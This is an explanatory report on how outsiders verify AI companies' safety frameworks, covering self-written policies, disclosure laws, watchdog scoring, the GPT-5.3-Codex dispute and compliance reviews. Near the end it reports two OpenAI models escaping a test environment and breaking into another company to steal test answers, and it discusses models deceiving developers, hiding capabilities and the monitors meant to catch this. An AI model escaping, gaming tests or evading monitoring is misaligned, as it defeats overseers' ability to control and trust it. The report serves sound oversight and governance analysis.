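# Verifying AI companies' safety commitments: self-written policies, disclosure laws and financial-style audits

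## What AI companies have promised and what checking a promise involves

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out the severe risks its models might pose, the point at which it would treat a model as dangerous, the protections it would then apply, and who in the company decides. The risks include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on essential infrastructure, and AI systems that escape their developers' control. Most companies that publish a framework are frontier AI developers, which build general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the day. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include systems up to a year behind the state of the art. The first framework dates from September 2023, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have since begun to refer to these documents in their rules. But each company writes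 its own, and outsiders have few ways to tell whether its staff followed it.

### The parts of a safety framework

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. These policies have much the same basic structure, at least in their ideal form. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an "if-then" relationship. If a model reaches a certain level of danger, the company must raise its protections to a matching level, or pause if it cannot.

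The "if" is a capability threshold, which describes something a model can do. The company's duties begin once a model has that ability, even if nobody has used it to cause harm. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A higher threshold covers systems that could replace the world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds of people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this type.

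A few thresholds have numbers attached, including Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress ran at double its earlier pace, with two years' progress in one, and automation plausibly explained much of the change. If an ordinary year brought three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, the gain would be ninefold. Two such years would compound to 9 × 9, so crossing the threshold would take about an 81-fold gain in a single year. Even with these numbers, Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize," and it revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July.

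A company tests a model to find out whether it has crossed a threshold. A test can easily understate what the model can do, for instance if the testers give it poor instructions or no tools, so some companies promise to draw out its full abilities, a practice called elicitation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found such a promise in seven of them and a timetable for testing in nine.

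The safeguards fall into two broad groups. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without restrictions. Deployment measures limit what users can get from the model. Anthropic's current protections against weapons misuse include classifiers (automated filters that look for dangerous requests and answers), access controls for trusted users, and payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters.

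The decision procedure comes last. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what follows for development and release. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the added risk small, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes the judgement calls on what the policy means. Anyone checking Anthropic's compliance will therefore sometimes encounter interpretations made by the person responsible for complying.

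In August 2026, OpenAI gave a public example of how a safety threshold works in practice. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, including cybersecurity, and METR's extracts show that it distinguishes two levels of danger. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, while a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company had reached that conclusion the night before, based on internal tests and expert assessments. The conclusion was a judgement about the evidence rather than a measurement crossing a fixed limit, so an outsider who wanted to check it would need to see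 the same evidence.

### From the first policies to the Seoul commitments

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic (2023) put the first version of its policy into effect on 19 September that year. Within weeks, ahead of the AI summit it hosted in November, the British government encouraged companies to publish their safety policies. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described the practice in terms that still apply: companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific mitigations at each, and are prepared to pause if the mitigations are not in place. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version of its own framework.

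At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to adopt what had been the practice of a few. The UK government published the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and METR counts four more companies that joined later. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. They also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not. They agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

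The pledge is much weaker on who would do the assessing. The sixth of its eight commitments is to adhere to the first five, through internal governance. The seventh is to publish information about how the company is carrying out the commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. The eighth is to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it, so a company that gives outsiders no access to its records can fully meet this commitment by saying so.

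By METR's count, twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories. Of the other six signatories, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published none. Little had changed by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gathered evidence up to 3 June for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated frameworks, while Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had none. The institute urged Mistral to publish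 a full one.

Companies' frameworks differ in what they cover. Nine of METR's twelve include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. NVIDIA and Cohere focus more on risks in particular fields of use than on catastrophes. Companies also rewrite their frameworks. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, the company separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it now states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. For anyone checking compliance, the change means that conduct that might have broken the policy in January could be consistent with it in March.

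A checker therefore has to work out which text applies. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, but the task is manageable because it keeps the old ones online with the changes marked (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI has two documents in force. In May it published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices line up with Californian and European requirements, and it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

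### What a check needs

Brundage and colleagues' definition of an audit covers most of what any check needs. They define it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards.

Verification requires a claim to check. "We ran this test before release" is well suited to checking because it is either true or false and the test would have left traces. Many of the most important claims are harder to check. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's written argument about how dangerous its models are, lists numbered claims such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. Log files could not settle this claim,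 so a checker would have to weigh the argument for it and would need to know what level of expected harm counts as low.

The checker needs criteria, the written rules or standards against which to measure the claim or the conduct behind it. Without them the checker can offer only an opinion. The checker also needs evidence. For the claim about the test, this might consist of the test results and the prompts that produced them, the emails in which managers approved the release, and interviews with the staff who did the work. Brundage and colleagues list all of these among the kinds of access a company might grant, but hardly any of this evidence is public. The checker must also be independent, because a developer that assesses itself is also trying to ship a product. Finally, someone must rely on the result, such as a government department choosing a supplier, an insurer setting a premium,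 a legislator or a member of the public. Their needs determine how thorough the work has to be.

People in the field use several words for such work, often interchangeably. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. They define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models or systems, or of the organisations that run them. Giving a model a set of questions about virology is evaluation, and so is studying how a company makes its release decisions. Assessment covers either or both. In what they call frontier AI auditing, a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information verifies the company's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The definition does not specify how thorough the auditor must be, and they propose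 a scale of assurance levels to express that.

A compliance review is a narrower check, by a third party, of whether a company followed its own safety framework. Anthropic promises to commission one about once a year, covering the main procedural commitments in its policy. The company says the review "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes."

### Three questions that people confuse

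Because of that limit, checking whether a company followed its own policy is separate from checking whether its factual statements are true or whether its safeguards meet a standard it did not write. Readers may take news that a company "passed a review" to mean that it passed all three checks, when the reviewer made only one.

A hypothetical company's framework requires a set of biological-weapons tests before every release and its safety officer's signature on the results. The staff run the tests on a new model, the officer signs, and the company releases it. The company states in its release report that outside biologists tested the released version, but they tested a version from three weeks earlier, before a last round of training. The model's main safeguard is a filter on dangerous questions. A government institute's standard requires such filters to withstand weeks of expert attack,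 but a skilled attacker gets past this one in an afternoon. The company has followed its policy, made a false statement and fallen short of the outside standard. A reviewer who compared its conduct only with the framework would correctly report full compliance. Another company might run its tests two days late, report the delay accurately and have a filter that meets the institute's standard. It would have broken its own policy, but its model might well be safer than the first company's.

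The question about the company's own policy would be the easiest to answer if the policy were precise. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks and found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", even for actions as serious as pausing development, so an observer often cannot determine whether they kept the commitment. Some promises can also be kept in more than one way. When Anthropic describes its protections in a risk report, it commits either to keep its practice in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy departures, so a departure that it reports as promised is not a breach.

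Checking a company's factual statements mostly requires access, but the value of the check depends on what the company chose to state. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a firm whose only claim is "we thought about safety before deploying this system." An auditor could verify that claim, and the public would be no better informed. They therefore want auditors to measure companies against relevant standards, including informal best practice, as well as against the companies' own claims. This is difficult because somebody has to write those standards, and people disagree about what they should contain. Anthropic warns that parties may have very different ideas of good risk assessment and mitigation.

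Outsiders have three main ways to assess AI companies' safety promises. In public judgement, researchers, journalists and advocacy groups read what the companies publish and grade or criticise it. Under a disclosure law such as California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework, comply with it and report certain information, but doesn't have to get that information checked first. In an audit, an independent party examines non-public evidence against set criteria and issues a conclusion for others to rely on.

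## Outsiders judging companies against their own safety policies

Watchdog groups, academics and journalists have made extensive use of safety frameworks, the reports that accompany new models, and press office replies to their questions to judge whether companies follow their own safety policies. They have also learned why they can rarely reach a firm answer from this material.

### Why published frameworks are hard to check

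Vague wording makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a company has followed its own safety policy. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it will have third parties test a model's dangerous capabilities if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". If a model comes out with no outside test, OpenAI may have judged the test unnecessary, failed to find a tester, or skipped a step it should have taken. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can't show that OpenAI broke its promise. Risk thresholds are often vague too. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often describe the risk they will not accept in words such as "severe", with no measurable condition, and all twelve companies they studied scored below 25% for defining their risk tolerance.

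Companies also leave important details for later. When OpenAI published its framework in April 2025, it had not worked out what safeguards a model at the Critical level would need. It said it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. In August 2026, eleven days after the company concluded that Astra might have reached it, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described revising the framework as future work. By then the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, while some work on Astra continued under its strictest security. Whether this satisfied the promise to halt depends on what safeguards the Critical level requires,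 which the framework had not specified.

Even a clear promise is of little use to outsiders if the evidence stays inside the company. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes one such case at Google. Its author, Gallagher, writes as a critic for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further tests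 and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along. That is plausible, but only Google knows which model Deep Think used and what the further tests found.

Some of this secrecy has good reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a programming model, summarises a longer internal report and leaves out details that could help attackers.

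The company also evaluates its own work. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints the group's members and makes the final decision, and can do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision, but everyone involved works for or governs the company that wants to release the model.

A numerical threshold makes it easier for outsiders to catch a lenient self-assessment. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. One week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a coding model. Because the threshold was numerical, the Midas Project could spot the mismatch from public information, but it had no power to reject xAI's explanation.

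### Scoring companies from public documents

In a study at SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues tried to make this kind of judgement systematic. They compared the frameworks with risk management in older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, giving 780 scores in total. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each score, they published their reasoning and the passages they relied on so that others could check the marking.

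Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The team calculated that a company matching the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% against a median of 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, in which a company's own staff check its operations independently of the people who run them. The median was also 0% for having a senior executive dedicated to risk, and only Anthropic described a similar post in detail.

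These scores rate documents, so a company with an active internal audit department might get zero because its framework does not mention the department, while another might score well for describing a procedure that its staff ignore. The team acknowledges this, and also that it scored the presence of commitments more than their quality. The results are therefore better evidence of what outsiders could hold a company to than of how safely the company behaves.

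In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that companies had done what they promised. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from fifteen AI companies, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and publicly reporting what models can do. Apple signed in 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and scored each of the sixteen companies 1 or 0 on each indicator. A company earned a 1 if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports so that companies controlled their own scores.

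OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. A zero could mean that a company did nothing, that it acted without saying so, or that the commitment barely applied to it. Only the commitment on public reporting, one of eight, required companies to publish anything, and they have sound security reasons not to disclose how they detect theft by employees. Some signatories hardly develop models at all.

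OpenAI's 83% also looks surprisingly high next to the other study, in which no company scored above 34%, but the researchers asked different questions. One of Wang and colleagues' indicators is whether a company advances AI safety research, which a large laboratory can satisfy by publishing a few papers. Stelling and colleagues asked whether companies had written down the kind of controls that a nuclear operator would have. A company can do well on Wang and colleagues' indicators even if outsiders can't tell when it would stop a release.

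### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the allegation and the company's reply.

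The misalignment safeguards in question are meant to prevent or catch a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging their research or hiding what it can do. The disputed line comes from a table in which OpenAI matches each level of capability to a risk and a response. For High cyber capability, one response is to require misalignment safeguards of the High standard, described in Appendix C.2, "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. But the line concerns use of the model inside OpenAI, so the public release date matters less than when the company's own staff and systems began using the model on a large scale.

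OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. In the system card, it called the existing wording ambiguous and promised to clarify it in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had completed the full testing and governance process and had not demonstrated long-range autonomy.

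In the framework's table, the phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the column describing the risk, next to the column describing the response. OpenAI warns there that a model able to get past its technical controls could, in conjunction with long-range autonomy, compromise its ability to track all other risks. OpenAI reads the safeguard as a response to that combination. The critics read the response column as written. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, the writer Steven Adler, and Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, all found the requirement unambiguous. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong from April 2025, was slightly more tentative. It listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability, but added the word "probably" after them.

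The wording probably mattered less than the two sides supposed, because both readings lead to the same question, whether GPT-5.3-Codex was capable of long-range autonomy. In Appendix C.2, OpenAI lists several claims that could establish that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient, including that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. So even on the critics' reading, OpenAI could have met the requirement by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. As evidence for such a claim, the appendix lists evaluations that "show the model cannot act autonomously". But OpenAI conceded in the system card that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had relied on stand-ins such as TerminalBench, a test of work at a computer's command line.

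Other results in the system card are mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had early access and observed the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. The model also completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios in OpenAI's simulated networks, which OpenAI took as a sign of improved long-horizon autonomy. But it solved none of a set of challenges from the security firm Irregular that involve planning and executing an attack in several stages. Mowshowitz argues that a company unable to rule out a dangerous ability should assume that the model has it. OpenAI had applied that rule to cybersecurity, but for autonomy it assumed the model lacked the ability unless there was evidence that it had it.

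OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring of the model's internal use would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. It reviewed that use only after the fact, so the monitoring could not stop harm as it happened. The company still took the results as a sign that the model had a low propensity for misalignment.

Documents inside OpenAI could have settled much of this. Drafts of the framework, or guidance to staff from the months after its publication, would show whether anyone had used the narrower reading before GPT-5.3-Codex was nearly ready. The results of the stand-in tests, and any pass mark staff had set in advance, would show how far the finding on autonomy could be relied on. Usage records would show how many employees and automated agents were using the model and from when, although the table gives no figure for "large-scale". The Safety Advisory Group's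 papers would show whether it had considered the requirement at all. Some of this evidence should exist, because OpenAI promises in the framework to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary, but The Midas Project had no right to see it. The California attorney general's office, which enforces the state law requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

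The same safeguard came up again in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, had escaped from a test environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, wrote that the models had reportedly operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Johnston also thought they had reached the Critical level, but acknowledged that OpenAI could dispute this because one part of the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels".

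The break-in suggests that OpenAI had little time to develop a proper test for this kind of autonomy, though it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same autonomy in February. In August OpenAI revealed that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and not covered every training run in which models used tools. Outsiders learned the extent of that gap from OpenAI's own account, after the incident.

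### Rewriting the promise: Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI said it was clarifying what it had always meant. Anthropic openly changed its mind and, in version 3.0 of its policy, dropped the commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher considers the earlier policy the strongest safety commitment any frontier company had made.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a reason for the change that affects how far anyone can trust a company's tests. Under the old rules, the people judging whether a model had crossed a certain threshold knew that finding it had could force Anthropic into a commercially devastating slowdown while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky says this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but he does not believe that it led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls.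 Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, gave *TIME* a more familiar reason, which was that Anthropic could not make commitments on its own while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky's account supports a softer consequence for crossing a threshold, since assessors with less at stake can be more candid. A critic could accept all of it and conclude instead that someone other than the company should decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Gallagher thinks the old requirements were sound and failed because they applied to Anthropic alone. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They reasoned that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for training would not tolerate safety commitments that cut into returns.

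The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse what it called a "walk-back on pause commitments", while praising the company for a comparatively detailed framework and for promising outside audits. Publicity like this is almost the only pressure outsiders can put on a company that rewrites its policy. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of Anthropic's policy, but other companies make that difficult. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that had weakened commitments without clear justification. They note that without a log of changes and reasons, an observer cannot easily distinguish a sensible adjustment from a retreat.

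Gallagher also objects to the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published shortly before California's law took effect. Anthropic wrote the framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed promises in its separate voluntary policy. Gallagher says the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, and Gallagher thinks this is because the company designed it to be easy to comply with.

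### The case for flexible policies

Defenders of flexible frameworks can concede most of these facts and still argue that tighter rules would make matters worse. Gallagher reports that Dean Ball regards the open-endedness of California's law as arguably a strength. Ball thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead. Aviation built up its safety rules over decades of accidents, and even Stelling and colleagues, who gave the harshest scores, allow that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI safety. They also allow that discretion may be a practical response to technical uncertainty.

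OpenAI's monitoring shows how a fixed rule could go wrong. The company's 2025 framework listed after-the-fact review of a model's logged actions among the possible safeguards against misalignment. By February 2026, OpenAI had judged its own after-the-fact monitoring inadequate for a safeguards report. By August, it had introduced detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The company estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If lawmakers had turned the 2025 list into a binding checklist, an inspector might have approved the weaker after-the-fact monitoring.

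Strict enforcement can also punish the wrong companies. Mowshowitz believes that OpenAI broke its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, but points out that a penalty would punish it for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. The Midas Project based much of its case on admissions in OpenAI's system card. A competitor that saw this might decide to promise less and publish a shorter report. Together with Karnofsky's point about pressure on assessors, this is a serious objection to any scheme that attaches heavy consequences to a company's own words and measurements.

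Wang and colleagues criticise the White House scheme but acknowledge that voluntary commitments let companies try different ways of reaching a goal, pursue aims other than minimising their legal risk, and use the same approach in countries with different laws.

These arguments are strongest where nobody yet knows which safeguard works. They are a much weaker excuse for a company that explains what its rule means only when it releases the model the rule applies to. Part of the Midas Project's complaint was that, if the framework was unclear, OpenAI could have clarified it before the release. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did about each part of it. This would leave companies free to choose their methods.

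OpenAI's framework says the company may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first assess that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. Stelling and colleagues worry that companies which measure risk against their competitors could lower standards together. An outsider could easily check whether OpenAI had announced the change, but would need the company's evidence to check its risk assessment.

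## Reviewers admitted to the companies to check policies and risk reports

The Midas Project could not see the records that might have settled its dispute with OpenAI. Since 2025, a few companies have shown some non-public records to outside reviewers who agreed to keep them confidential. METR has done much of the reviewing. The company usually picks the reviewer, decides what the reviewer sees and keeps some control over publication, so how much a reader can conclude from a review depends partly on its terms.

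Outsiders can carry out compliance reviews, and they can also review a risk report to judge whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion about how dangerous its models are. Researchers have planned compliance reviews in detail, but most of the reviews that have been made public cover risk reports and the tests behind them.

### The GovAI proposal for compliance reviews

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could voluntarily commission such a review. Homewood works at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The paper addresses six design questions: who does the review, what evidence they use, how they measure compliance, what outsiders learn, what happens if the company falls short, and when reviews take place.

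No existing type of firm has all the skills these reviews need. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) know how to check compliance and handle sensitive information, but know little about frontier AI. Organisations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, know frontier AI but are weaker in those other areas, and had never done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues published their paper. The paper therefore suggests pairing the two types of firm.

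Evidence for these reviews can be sorted into four tiers. Organisation charts and board minutes show how a company intends to govern itself. Internal reports and approval emails show whether it has set up the procedures. To learn whether staff follow those procedures in practice, a reviewer needs to conduct interviews or watch the work. System logs and direct tests of the models give the strongest evidence and carry the greatest security risk. A reviewer who sees only charts and minutes could confirm that a company has a safety officer, but could easily miss that staff routinely bypass that person.

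Vague promises are as much of a problem for an invited reviewer as for a watchdog group. One solution is to translate each promise into controls, which are specific practices that a reviewer can look for. For example, suppose a company promises to keep its safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release. The controls might include two named people who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of the threats and a meeting after each release. The reviewer would then test a random set of controls. But the company, or a firm it hires, writes the controls before the review and could choose ones that are easy to meet.

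Homewood and colleagues combine their answers into three versions, and a company can mix them:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Evidence | Charts, minutes and public documents | Also procedural records and staff interviews | All four tiers, including logs and model tests |
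| Yardstick | The framework's own wording | A short set of controls | A detailed set of controls |
| What outsiders learn | That a review took place | The overall result; selected parties see a summary | A summary; selected parties see detailed results |
| If the company falls short | No delay to its plans | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in a broader set of key areas |
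| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

They think leading companies could carry out the minimalist or the more ambitious version on their first attempt. Under the minimalist version, the public would learn very little, because a company could announce that a review had taken place without publishing the result. Even under the comprehensive version, the company could withhold sources it considers especially sensitive and decide which of the reviewer's findings it agrees with before delaying anything.

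Part of the case for admitting reviewers comes from research on other kinds of audit. Employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and they sometimes tell an outsider about problems they have kept from senior managers. The board and competitors would also learn whether staff follow the policy the board approved. This matters for competitors because some companies, including OpenAI and Meta, define acceptable risk partly by what others release.

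One of the main risks of admitting reviewers is a security breach. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach banking data at Capital One. Reviews also take money and management time, which are harder for smaller companies to spare. A reviewer who wants to keep a large client may be too lenient, creating a false sense of security. Staff may withhold information because they fear retaliation or breaching their confidentiality agreements. A finding that the company knew about a danger and did nothing could also help someone sue it for negligence.

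The proposed remedies come from industries that are used to audits: secure reading rooms, a log of every file the reviewer opens, private interviews, and a rule against hiring a reviewer that also sells the company other services. These measures address leaks and employees' fear of speaking openly better than they address lenient reviews, because the company would still choose its reviewer.

### What Anthropic's yearly review would cover

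By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had promised to commission compliance reviews. Anthropic now promises a yearly review limited to procedure.

Many of Anthropic's procedural commitments are easy to check. The company promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, to share the final unredacted version with at least 200 employees, and to update its board every quarter on staff reports of possible breaches of the policy. A reviewer could check these promises against the publication dates, access records and board papers.

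Anthropic's policy does not specify who picks the compliance reviewer, what the reviewer may see or whether anyone will publish the result. The company does not appear to have published a compliance review. The most detailed public account of lapses under the policy is still Anthropic's own, from October 2024.

That self-assessment found four shortfalls. Staff finished one round of tests three days late. They also replaced some test tasks without updating the policy, although its ambiguous wording may have required an update. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and taking the best. The tests in one field were not designed to provide the safety margin mentioned in the policy, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. In the next version of the policy, it extended the interval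 between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

An outside compliance reviewer could have confirmed the three-day delay by checking dates. It would be harder to determine whether the missing elicitation techniques led Anthropic to underestimate its model's capabilities. That would take someone who understands the tests, and it would go beyond checking whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

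### Reviewing OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI consulted METR and other outside reviewers in 2025, before it released gpt-oss-120b. Anyone can download this open-weight model and train it further, so OpenAI could not recall it after release. The company wanted to know whether an attacker could use further training to raise the model to the High level of danger in cybersecurity or in biology and chemistry. Its researchers simulated this attack, which they called malicious fine-tuning, and METR (2025) reviewed their methods.

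OpenAI set narrow terms. Reviewers could suggest additional tests or better ways to draw out dangerous abilities, if OpenAI could carry out the suggestion within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model as a whole or consider whether OpenAI should release it. METR received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI had put through the same training, and then met the researchers to ask questions.

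METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of biology laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three of OpenAI's four biology tests, so the ProtocolQA result might determine whether a model counted as High. After the review, OpenAI reported results on a corrected version of the test, because an earlier version had overstated what models could do. It also trained gpt-oss on laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors, to make the simulated attack more realistic. OpenAI counted nine recommendations as adopted, while METR counted eight and considered one more only partly addressed. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High level even after this training.

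OpenAI partly addressed METR's recommendation that it give clear criteria for calling a model High. It first replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning that staff had fixed them in advance. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them, so METR could not check them, although it had helped OpenAI measure the model better.

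A nondisclosure agreement also required OpenAI to approve METR's public account. METR removed one passage at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions. The passage compared the published paper with an earlier draft, which OpenAI considered confidential. It showed how the company had responded to the request for clear criteria, the point on which METR was least satisfied.

As METR notes, a 2025 report on third-party assessments by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI companies, calls this kind of work a "methodology review". The term fits the gpt-oss case well. Outsiders examined how OpenAI ran its tests, but OpenAI still decided what the results meant and whether to release the model. A company has good reason to like this arrangement, since OpenAI got better tests within a few weeks and kept its full authority over the release.

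### METR's review of the pilot sabotage report

The same summer, Anthropic gave METR the broader task of reviewing a risk report. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own, against their developers' intentions, in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible. They wrote the report as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later take on under its policy, and an internal team also reviewed it.

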